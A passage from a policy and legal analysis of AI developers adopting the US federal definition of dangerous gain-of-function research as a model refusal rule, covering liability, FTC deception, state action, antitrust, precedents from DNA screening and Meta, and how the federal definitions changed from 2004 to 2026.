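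The company argues that it used the government's definition of dangerous biology. This argument would have some force, because using that definition shows that the company thought about the danger and didn't invent a limit to suit itself. The families could fairly reply that the definition governs grants, not chatbots. Officials also left the control of natural pathogens largely to the select agent regulations, so a company that adopted only the funding policy adopted only part of the government's approach. The families' lawyers would also argue that other models refuse such requests, and they would ask for the company's own tests to see whether it knew what its model could do.

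In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the question as a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose blocking this kind of coaching would interrupt 50,000 legitimate conversations a year, at an average cost of $20. B is then $1 million a year. If the block would have cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster by one in a thousand, it was worth $2 million a year and the company should have used it. If it would have cut the chance by only one in ten thousand, it was worth $200,000 a year and the company acted reasonably without it. Juries seldom calculate like this, but the experts would argue about these quantities. The DGOF definition doesn't provide the cost of the block or the size of the risk.

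The company's best defences have little to do with borrowing federal definitions. It could argue that the man would have succeeded with a textbook, so the model made no difference. It could blame the man, though a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if it should have foreseen that crime. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The company might also claim protection under the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, but it is unsettled whether that law covers text a model generates.

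If the man instead asks for help making a pathogen resistant to treatment, which falls within the announced rule, and the classifier misses it, the definition helps the families. It shows that the company foresaw this danger and considered refusal a feasible precaution. The company can reply that no classifier catches everything, and a jury may accept that if the company tested its classifier and fixed known weaknesses. Courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, partly because doing so would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. But many would let the jury see the rule.

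The state AI laws could make the second case worse for the company. According to the New York text and LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the New York and Illinois laws don't give private parties a right to sue over violations. But New York's law leaves existing remedies intact, so the families could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In California, violating a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence. If the company had put its DGOF rule in its SB 53 framework and then failed to follow it, the families might argue that this violated the statute and triggered the presumption. If that argument succeeded, the voluntary rule would become close to a legal duty. No court seems to have ruled on it, and the company would answer that legislators gave enforcement to the attorney general alone.

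### Announcing a standard and not applying it

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the policy it has followed since 1983, the Commission considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

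A voluntary standard can lead to such a case. Companies didn't have to join the Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. But the Commission brought cases against companies that claimed to take part after their certification had lapsed, or without ever completing it.

An AI company could make a similar mistake by understating or overstating what its model refuses. If it advertises that the model refuses only DGOF requests, a toxicologist may buy a year's subscription and then find most of her work blocked. If it advertises that the model refuses all DGOF requests but the classifier misses a third of them, a hospital may choose the product for a safety feature that is less reliable than advertised. In both cases the claim probably mattered to the customer. It would also be a mistake to tell users that "federal rules require" a refusal when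 they don't.

SB 53 adds a narrower prohibition on materially false or misleading statements. It covers what any developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and what a large developer says about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company would have a good claim to that exemption if it measured its classifier before describing it, but a poor one if it copied the federal definition into its policy without checking whether the classifier followed it.

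Accurate wording avoids most of the danger. Anthropic, for example, discloses that its classifier blocks a margin of probably harmless requests, so a customer who reads this can't reasonably expect every harmless question to get through. A company that publishes no definition makes fewer claims for a regulator to test, so some lawyers will no doubt advise silence. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid making claims altogether.

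### When a private choice becomes government action

The First Amendment restrains the government and doesn't stop private companies from refusing to discuss a subject. If a company refuses to answer a user's question about a virus, the user has no constitutional claim against it unless the government is really responsible for the refusal. Adopting a government definition might seem to make that exception more likely to apply.

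*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) suggests that borrowing a federal definition usually doesn't turn a company's decisions into government action. Patients in New York nursing homes challenged decisions to transfer them to facilities that provided less care. The state paid for most of their treatment and regulated the homes extensively, but the Supreme Court held that the decisions were private because doctors and administrators made them on medical grounds. A state is responsible for a private decision when it coerces the decision or encourages it so strongly that the law should treat it as the state's own. The government does neither when a company chooses on its own to use the federal definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

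A user's lawyer would point out that the doctors in *Blum* applied professional standards that the state hadn't written, whereas the company applies a definition that the White House wrote. That could matter if officials had also pressed the company to adopt it. Otherwise, using the government's definition probably doesn't make the company a state actor, just as a bookshop doesn't become a government agency by refusing to stock books that a public library has withdrawn.

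In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had urged insurers to cut ties with it and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if that insurer complied. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation, because officials may try to persuade companies but may not use threats to make them suppress speech on the government's behalf. The same department will house the office that administers the RAISE Act. If that office privately told a developer to refuse all questions about gain-of-function work or face an investigation, the resulting rule would not be voluntary, even if the developer later said it was.

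Such pressure is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had started before much of the pressure began. An AI company also has its own reasons to block dangerous biology. A user would need evidence linking a specific refusal to an official's demand, and a dated record of why the company chose its rule would usually defeat the claim. The record would help less with a trusted access programme in which officials approve participants, because the government may have made part of the decision.

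The company may also want protection from the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards. A developer could argue by analogy that choosing what its model will discuss is also expression, and that a state can't force the model to answer. Using a federal definition shouldn't weaken that argument, since a newspaper's pages are still its own expression when it follows an outside style guide.

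The analogy is less secure. *Moody* concerned posts written by people, and the majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a suit over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts also decline to treat chatbot output as speech, a company will have less constitutional protection for its model's answers and refusals.

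### Rivals that adopt one definition

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic each read the DGOF definition and separately decided to use it, they would not have made an agreement. The advantage of a public definition is that rivals can adopt the same rule without talking to each other.

If AI companies agreed through an industry body to refuse the same requests, their legal position would be less clear. Courts usually judge joint safety standards by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, and many survive. But a safety purpose isn't a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy structures. The Supreme Court rejected this because the law doesn't let competitors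 decide that competition itself is dangerous. A published standard that covers a narrow set of hazardous requests and leaves each company free to be stricter would be fairly easy to defend. An agreement on which customers may have access to biology models, or on what to charge them, would be much harder, even if every company cited the same federal policy.

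## What happened when other private bodies adopted government lists and norms?

Private bodies that borrowed public rules quickly got a common starting point, then spent years fixing the rules where they didn't fit. DNA manufacturers adopted federal lists of pathogens, Meta adopted US terrorist designations, and social media companies adopted the language of international human rights law.

### Gene synthesis companies

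Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers upload. In 2002, scientists in New York showed the danger by making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without any live virus to start from.

Gene synthesis companies borrowed the select agent list. The regulations behind the list cover some genetic material, but they don't require sellers to check every order. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the practice of checking orders to the period after the anthrax letters of 2001, when the company Blue Heron tested software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. In November 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced a shared protocol for checking sequences and customers. In October 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services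 (HHS) issued voluntary guidance advising sellers of double-stranded DNA to check orders against the select agent list and, for foreign customers, also against the pathogens and toxins on the Commerce Department's export control list.

The companies wanted clear rules partly because a 2004 law had been vague. It made synthesising the smallpox virus without authorisation a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison, but its definition of the virus was so loose that it arguably covered the harmless relative used as a vaccine. Manufacturers feared that filling an innocent order could make them accomplices to a felony. They also wanted to protect their reputation after a *Guardian* reporter, using an invented company name, bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 for delivery to a London house.

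HHS chose existing legal lists because they spared companies from deciding for themselves which sequences were dangerous. It would also have been odd to restrict DNA from an organism that anyone could lawfully buy. Some commenters asked for a broader definition, but HHS answered that nobody could yet write objective criteria for one. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives another argument for voluntary guidelines, which is that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology does.

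The borrowing worked well at first. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely complied with guidance that had no legal force. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), the consortium's shared baseline made it harder for a customer to keep trying suppliers until one agreed to sell. The baseline also reached places that American policy didn't. China has no national screening rules, but its large manufacturers BGI and Tsingke joined the consortium.

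HHS considered the industry's existing protocols when it wrote its guidance, so the companies also had some official endorsement of what they already did.

The weaknesses came from the list and the lack of enforcement. Some in the industry thought the 2010 guidance set a lower standard than companies already followed. In 2018, Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't regulated, but it belongs to the same genus as smallpox, and a similar method would probably work for smallpox.

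In a more embarrassing test, published in May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply it. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it said its members had screened both sequence and customer correctly. That is a fair objection to the figure of 36 out of 38. But it also means that the companies were willing in large part because of where the orders came from, so the test is as much evidence about relying on institutional credentials as about matching sequences to a list.

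In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". He says screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win the customer.

HHS revised its guidance in October 2023. It extended the advice from listed organisms to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, and cut the length that companies should check from 200 units of genetic code to 50. This closed the gap that horsepox had exposed, but companies that had relied on a list now had to judge for themselves which sequences were dangerous. HHS conceded that a database of such sequences "may not yet exist", and encouraged industry to help build one.

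### Selling DNA while the federal text was unsettled

In 2024, the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* turned voluntary screening into a funding condition. Scientists with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance. The condition applied to buyers, but federally funded laboratories are such a large part of the market that sellers had a strong reason to comply. The consortium revised its protocol in September 2024 to match the framework.

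*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) gives the planned timetable, with basic screening to start on 26 April 2025 and the stricter 50-unit check on 13 October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

Meanwhile, people disagreed about which text applied. Epstein and colleagues describe the 2024 framework as rescinded. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's own page, stated only that agencies "will revise or replace" it. Some researchers thought the 2023 guidance still stood, while others thought the framework had replaced it and then ceased to apply. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) told lawyers that the stricter standard would begin on 13 October, although the guidance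 needed to apply it still hadn't appeared.

The companies mostly carried on and left their public statements alone:

- Eurofins Genomics' *us framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance* still declared compliance with the 2024 framework in September 2025.
- Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *sequence screening* still described its guidelines in July 2026 as compliant with Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked in January 2025.
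- Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* contains a promise to update the statement promptly if the framework changes.

An out-of-date citation doesn't show that a company stopped screening. The consortium's protocol had its own text and database, so members could keep applying it even if federal policy changed. For example, it required them to keep screening records for eight years, when the federal minimum was three. A company whose only rule was "we follow the federal framework" would have had much less of its own to keep applying.

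Some people asked for stronger rules in the meantime. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) set out a research consortium's recommendation that suppliers should have to pass an outside assessment instead of vouching for themselves. A year later, after DNA sellers had tried borrowed and voluntary rules for more than fifteen years, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for screening to be required by law. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

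The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 units or more with a tool verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, which companies had lacked since 2010. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks it can lose its funding for up to five years.

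The new policy is still only a condition of federal funding. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and those laboratories may buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. Bills in the Senate and House would extend screening to all suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper account of a report in *Science*, quotes biosecurity specialists who welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt thought a hostile buyer could still split an order among suppliers, and Drew Endy doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do its part on time.

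### Meta and the American terrorist lists

Meta bans organisations and people it considers dangerous from Facebook and Instagram, and restricts what everyone else may say about them. The strictest tier of its policy includes groups that the US State Department designates as foreign terrorist organisations, and people and groups on a sanctions list of "specially designated global terrorists". Meta also adds others on its own judgment, such as hate groups.

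Part of this is legal compliance. Knowingly providing services to a designated foreign terrorist organisation is a crime, so Meta has good reason to deny one an account. But the law doesn't generally require a company to delete users' praise for such a group. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping listed groups even with peaceful advocacy, but accepted that people may independently speak in their favour. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that platforms weren't liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group's supporters had used their services. Meta's limits on ordinary users therefore go beyond what the law clearly requires, and that extra part is a borrowed rule.

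Meta was badly placed to decide which of the world's armed movements are terrorists, and the designations gave it a ready answer. Moderators in different countries could use the same list, and Meta could cite a public authority when a listed group's supporters complained.

Outsiders first saw the combined list in October 2021, when Sam Biddle published a leaked copy in *The Intercept*. It had more than 4,000 entries, and nearly 1,000 in the terrorism section were marked as coming from the US sanctions list. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, objected that the harshest penalties fell on heavily Muslim regions and communities. American militias, whose members are mostly white, were largely in a tier with looser limits. Brian Fishman, who then ran the policy at Facebook, replied that the leaked copy was incomplete and that the company kept the list secret because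 banned groups try to evade it.

Some of the bias was Meta's own, since it decided which tier the militias went in. But a list drawn up for American foreign policy was always likely to contain more foreign Islamist groups than domestic ones, because the State Department can designate only foreign organisations. Meta carried that emphasis into a rule for users everywhere.

Complaints that Meta removed too much reached the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta created. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. In 2021, the Board considered Meta's removal of an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US designates as a terrorist organization. Meta's own guidance allowed people to discuss his prison conditions, but the company had lost track of that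 guidance for three years. In 2022, the Board overturned the removal of an Indian newspaper's report that the Taliban would reopen schools for girls.

The consultancy BSR, which Meta hired after an earlier Board recommendation, reported in 2022 that the company had removed too much Arabic content during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, but found no intentional bias. Palestinians were more likely to break the rule because Hamas, a designated group, governed Gaza, and people there could hardly discuss schools or hospitals without mentioning it.

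Meta declined the Board's recommendation to publish the names on its list, but it was more willing to change the rule. It defined its terms more closely, and in 2023 it allowed more news reporting and political discussion. In March 2024, the Board asked it to stop automatically removing the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", when people used it for someone on the list. The word has several meanings, and it accounted for more removals under Meta's rules than any other word or phrase. In July, Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they also contained signs of violence or broke another rule.

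The US government has changed its own lists a good deal since then. In February 2025, the State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as terrorist organisations. It redesignated Yemen's Houthi movement in March. In July, it revoked the designation of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had led the overthrow of Syria's government. In November, the US removed the group's former leader Ahmed al-Sharaa, by then Syria's president, from the sanctions list. In January 2026, it designated branches of the Muslim Brotherhood in Lebanon, Egypt and Jordan.

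Meta's policy refers to US designations without fixing a date, so on paper each addition took effect at once. This probably changed little for the cartels, because Meta already banned major criminal organisations. The Brotherhood designations could matter more, since the movement has included politicians and charities as well as militants, and users might praise any of them. In an earlier case, the US designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2019, and Instagram removed posts supporting their commander Qassem Soleimani after an American strike killed him in January 2020. The company cited sanctions law.

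Removals are less predictable, because Meta can keep a group on its own list after the government drops it. The list is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell when Syrians became free to praise Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. For several months in 2025, the rules, read literally, would have barred them from glorifying the group their president had led to power.

Meta moved faster with a group it had chosen to list itself. It had banned praise of Ukraine's Azov unit, which has far-right origins but which the US had not designated as a terrorist group. In February 2022, according to *The Intercept*, Meta made an exception for praise of the unit's role in defending Ukraine against Russia. It could do that in days because it didn't need to consider American sanctions.

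### Social media companies and international human rights law

In a 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to base their content rules on international human rights law. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech only through a clear law, for one of a few listed purposes such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and only as far as necessary. The covenant binds states. Under a separate set of UN principles from 2011, businesses should respect human rights, but those principles aren't law.

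Kaye thought the alternatives to human rights law were worse. A company that followed national laws would have to enforce repressive governments' censorship, and a company that followed its own preferences would have no principled basis for its decisions. Human rights law would give companies a vocabulary that people in most countries share, and a reason to resist when a government demanded a deletion. It would also require whoever wanted to remove speech to justify removing it.

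Facebook said in 2019 that it looked to international human rights standards when writing its rules, and Meta has had a corporate human rights policy since 2021. The Oversight Board applies the tests of clarity, legitimate purpose and necessity, which also apply to states. The tests proved useful in 2021, when the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length on grounds of clarity, because no published rule provided for such a penalty. Facebook then set a term of two years.

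The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), doubted that the principles could do much more than this. She accepted that they might improve how companies explain themselves. Her objection can be put in steps:

1. Human rights law states broad tests, and experts who apply them in good faith disagree about hard cases.
2. States have courts and other bodies to settle such disagreements, but most companies interpret the law for themselves.
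3. A company can therefore usually find a respectable reading that supports the rule it already wanted.
4. If it then presents that rule as what human rights require, it gains authority that the law hasn't really given it.

One of the Board's decisions supports the first step. In 2021 it considered a Dutch video of an adult in blackface as Zwarte Piet, a character in a children's festival. The majority upheld the video's removal because such caricatures harm Black people. A minority thought the evidence of harm was too weak to justify removing the video. Both sides used the same human rights tests, and neither had obviously misread them.

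A defender of Kaye's view could answer that courts disagree too, and that this doesn't make constitutional law useless. The losing side in the Zwarte Piet case knew what it had to show, and would have known less under a rule against "offensive content". Published decisions can also narrow the disagreement over time. This is a good answer for the few cases that reach the Board, but a weaker one for the millions of daily removals that no panel reads.

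Susan Benesch, who studies dangerous speech, argued in *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020) that the law needs interpretation before a company can use it, because some of its provisions make sense only for governments. For example, a state may restrict speech to protect national security, but a company has no national security of its own. The requirement that rules be clear is much easier to apply to companies.

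Later events support Douek's worry about enforcement. Twitter dismissed its human rights team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April, the Board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and had published nothing to show that it had first examined their effects on human rights. Meta could ignore the complaint without breaking any law, though its earlier promise to respect human rights made the complaint easier to make.

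### How the cases compare with AI biology rules

The DGOF definition combines a list of seven outcomes with a broad condition, so a company that adopts it could face both dangers that the list omits and arguments over what counts as a serious consequence for society.

| Borrower | What it borrowed | Who can appeal | Freedom to depart from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis companies | Lists of organisms, later extended by a test of what a sequence does | Customers can ask the company to reconsider; HHS rejected a formal process in 2010 | Free to be stricter; looser screening will cost them federally funded customers |
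| Meta, dangerous organisations | Lists of groups and people | Users, to Meta and then the Oversight Board; listed groups have no published route | Free to add names; sanctions law limits its freedom to ignore them |
| Social media companies, human rights | Principles | Users, to the company; on Meta's services also to the Board | Wide |
| An AI developer citing DGOF | Seven outcomes and an open-ended condition | Whoever the developer allows | Wide, unless it has promised otherwise |

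The DNA companies are the closest match in subject. They screen both the order and the customer, much as an AI developer combines a classifier with trusted access, and their experience favours having a private protocol that can outlast the federal text. The comparison fails because they sell a different kind of product. A DNA order is a string of letters that software can compare with a database, whereas a question about a virus can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the person does with the answer. A DNA company can also hold an order for a few days while it calls the laboratory. And some of the DNA it sells is itself a select agent, so shipping it to the wrong person can break the law, but a chatbot's explanation of the same gene isn't a select agent.

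HHS refused customers an appeal because companies already turn down orders for many reasons. The lack of an appeal was more tolerable in a market with dozens of suppliers than it would be among a few AI developers.

Meta's case is closer in scale to an AI developer's, since Meta also uses automated systems to apply a rule to enormous numbers of people. It suggests that a borrowed list most burdens the people who can't avoid dealing with what is on it. Lassa fever is an ordinary medical problem in Nigeria, and the virus that causes it is a select agent. A model that treated every question about select agents as suspicious would obstruct a Nigerian doctor more than a Norwegian one. But Meta works under a legal threat that an AI developer doesn't face, because no statute makes it a crime just to discuss DGOF research. The developer is therefore freer to correct a bad biology rule it has borrowed,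 and has less excuse for keeping it.

Human rights law, unlike the DGOF definition, was at least written about restrictions on speech. It also requires a company that cites Article 19 to justify removing something, whereas citing DGOF gives a company a reason to refuse. A developer could use both, taking the dangerous outcomes from the research policy and the tests of clarity and necessity from human rights law. Douek's objection would still apply to the hard cases. The analogy between platforms and AI companies is weakest on secrecy, because a platform can usually publish the post it removed for people to debate, but an AI company can't publish a dangerous protocol to prove it was right to withhold it.

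## What happens to a borrowed rule when the government changes its definition?

When the government changes a definition, the effect on a borrowed rule depends on how the company wrote it. If the rule cites the definition as of a stated date, it stays the same and goes out of date. If it cites whatever policy is current, it changes on paper at once, without anyone at the company deciding that it should, but the classifier keeps enforcing the old version until someone retrains it.

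The government changed its definition in May 2025 and again in July 2026, so any company that borrowed it at the start of 2025 has already had this problem twice.

### The definitions from 2004 to 2026

The federal categories grew out of the Fink Report of 2004, and separate policies on pandemic pathogens followed. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the later policies were a response to papers published in 2012, in which scientists had made a highly virulent pathogen spread more easily.

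| Date | Document | Definition | Scope | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink Report | Seven kinds of experiment | Advice only | Recommended review |
| 2012 | DURC policy | 15 listed agents and toxins, with seven outcomes | Research the government funds or conducts | Review by federal agencies |
| 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Same agents and outcomes | Institutions with federal life-sciences money | Review by the institution as well |
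| 2017 | Framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people, after an enhancement | Research funded by the health department | Review by the department before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | A much longer list of agents, with nine outcomes (DURC); PEPP | Federally funded institutions, from 6 May 2025 | Review and an approved plan to reduce risk |
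| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Seven outcomes, if they could have significant consequences for society | Federally funded research | Funding suspended at home and ended in some countries |
| May and June 2025 | NIH notices | The order's definition | NIH funding | No new applications, then suspension or termination |
| July 2026 | DGOF policy | Seven outcomes, now including a substantial risk of one | Federally funded research | Barred; potential DGOF reviewed |

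The outcomes have changed less than the rest of the policy. The seven in the 2026 policy match the seven in the 2012 policy almost word for word, although the Biden administration reworked them into nine in between. Officials kept changing the range of organisms covered and what happened to a project that qualified. They expected to make changes from the start. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) lists collecting information for an updated policy as one of its purposes.

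### One day before the 2024 policy took effect

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before institutions had to start complying with the US Government's 2024 policy.

Some institutions had only just updated their paperwork. On 29 April, HRI (2025), a New York nonprofit that administers research grants, told its scientists to use a revised proposal form that cited the 2024 policy, though the citation combined the titles of the 2014 and 2024 policies. The same month, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) praised the 2024 policy as "a strong step" that had taken more than two years of dialogue.

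HRI had changed its form because of a January notice explaining how NIH would apply the 2024 policy (NIH, 2025). NIH rescinded that notice on 7 May, eight days after HRI's update. The replacement, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), barred new competitive applications for research that met the order's definition. It also called the 2024 policy "proposed", although the government had issued it as final a year earlier.

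NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June went further, ending support for such research in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest. Scientists had until 30 June to check their own projects. NIH did not rescind the May and June notices when the new policy came out, and it still relied on both to keep projects paused.

It is harder to say what happened to the 2024 policy itself. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, write that the president rescinded it through the order. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, which isn't the same as repealing it. NIH announced only that the order superseded NIH's own implementation of the policy. The replacement was due by 2 September 2025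 and arrived more than ten months late. The United States Government described it as replacing the 2024 policy, which suggests that the policy had still existed until then. For over a year, careful readers could disagree about which definition was current.

### From lists to consequences, and from review to prohibition

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, the first step was to check whether a project used one of 15 agents. The 2024 policy kept this step for DURC but widened the list to all select agents, all NIH Risk Group 4 agents (the most dangerous class) and most Risk Group 3 agents. The 2026 policy dropped the list. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

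That description is right about DURC but slightly overstates the overall change, because the policies on pandemic pathogens had never used a list. Those policies defined a pathogen by how it would probably spread and how ill it would make people.

The change makes a borrowed rule harder to automate. A classifier can recognise the names of 15 agents fairly reliably, but to apply the 2026 definition it has to predict whether an experiment on an organism that may not have been in its training data could overwhelm hospitals or damage trade in a crop.

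The new policy also changed what happens to research that meets the definition. Under the 2024 policy, scientists could do DURC or PEPP research if the funder approved a plan to reduce the risk, and they then reported on it once a year for DURC and twice a year for PEPP. The main exception was that NIH would not fund either kind in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The 2026 policy bars DGOF wherever it takes place, which NIH's director described as "for the first time, an explicit prohibition".

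A company that borrows a definition may not notice when the government changes how it treats the research that definition covers. If the company refused all help with DURC in April 2025, it was stricter than the government, which allowed most of that work after review. A trusted access programme would have matched government policy more closely. Refusal fits DGOF better, and trusted access is a reasonable counterpart to the review of potential DGOF.

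### The agency guidance

The agencies' guidance on the 2026 policy was due on 17 November 2026, but no agency seems to have published its guidance by early December. NIH's web page of rules, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, had no such guidance in early September. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November and mentioned no guidance, though such a summary could easily have left it out.

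The agencies may not consider themselves late. The November date comes from the policy's implementation section, but the opening section allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

The suspension from the 2025 order continues until agencies issue the guidance and set up the independent review body. NIH will therefore use a wider definition to decide the future of projects it paused under the order's definition. A company that promises to follow "the federal definition" needs to specify which one it means.

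### Three ways to write a borrowed rule

Suppose a company decided in January 2025 that its model shouldn't help plan dangerous laboratory work. It could have written a rule with a fixed reference: "We don't help with research covered by the US policy issued on 6 May 2024." The rule's meaning would then depend on a text that anyone could look up and nobody could change.

Or it could have written a rule that follows the policy as it changes: "We don't help with research covered by current US policy on dangerous biology." OpenAI's biodefense footnote works this way, since it covers the 2025 order and any successor. Naming the order makes the footnote clearer than "current policy" would be, but people could still disagree about what counts as a successor. If two agencies interpret DGOF differently in their guidance, OpenAI will have to choose between them or decide that neither counts.

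The company could also have written the rule in its own words and acknowledged its sources: "We don't help anyone re-create an extinct virus that could cause a serious outbreak, create a mirror organism, or make a disease agent resistant to the drugs that treat it. We drew on US policy and on later scientific advice." This rule would stay the same if federal policy changed.

Federal agencies must use a fixed reference when they write a private body's technical standard into a regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations limits them to the approved edition, not later revisions. Otherwise, a private body could change the law by revising its own document. A company that chooses a moving reference lets the government change the company's rule in the same way. Nothing forbids this, but the company should at least choose it deliberately.

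A rule that cites a fixed version of a policy can still change if that policy relies on other documents. The 2024 policy defined its agents partly by reference to the select agent list, which officials must review every two years, and to the Risk Groups in NIH's guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace those guidelines and move the Risk Groups into supplementary material. A company that cited the 2024 policy would also have to specify which version of each list it meant, or its rule could change when either list changed.

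### Three research topics under three policies

The effect is easiest to see with particular topics, so the table shows how laboratory work on three topics is classified under the 2014, 2024 and 2026 policies.

| Topic | 2014 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing an extinct virus | Reviewed if the virus was one of the 15 listed agents | Reviewed if the virus could cause a human pandemic | Barred if it could have serious consequences for society |
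| Creating a mirror organism | Not covered | Probably not covered | Barred on the same condition |
| Making tuberculosis resistant to drugs | Not covered | Probably not covered | Barred or reviewed, depending on the likely result and its consequences |

Coverage of extinct viruses narrowed in 2024 and widened again in 2026. The 2014 list included an eradicated cattle virus, so re-creating it could count as DURC. In 2024, officials moved the outcome about extinct agents into the category for human pandemics, which wouldn't normally include a cattle virus. The 2026 definition covers animals, so it includes the virus again and bans re-creating it.

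The earlier policies didn't cover mirror organisms. These organisms don't exist yet, so nobody had put them on a list of agents, and the best-known warning about them, from 38 scientists writing in *Science*, appeared in December 2024, after those policies came out. Officials added them to the 2026 policy in a footnote to the first outcome.

The 2014 policy listed 15 agents, and the tuberculosis bacterium wasn't one of them. The 2024 policy included drug resistance as an outcome, but the agent had to be listed too, as Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* states. That policy covered most of Risk Group 3, which includes the tuberculosis bacterium, but tuberculosis was probably one of the exceptions. The list disappeared in 2026, so coverage now depends on whether the experiment is likely to produce a resistant strain and how much harm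 that strain could do.

The next table applies the company's three possible rules to requests for help planning each kind of work. It assumes that no other rule applies and that the classifier follows the written rule perfectly, which no real classifier does.

| Request | Fixed reference, all three dates | Moving reference, 1 May 2025 | Moving reference, 1 June 2025 | Moving reference, 1 August 2026 | Own wording, all three dates |
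|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct virus | Refuse if it could cause a human pandemic | Refuse if it is on the 2014 list | Refuse if the consequences could be serious | Refuse if the consequences could be serious | Refuse if it could cause a serious outbreak |
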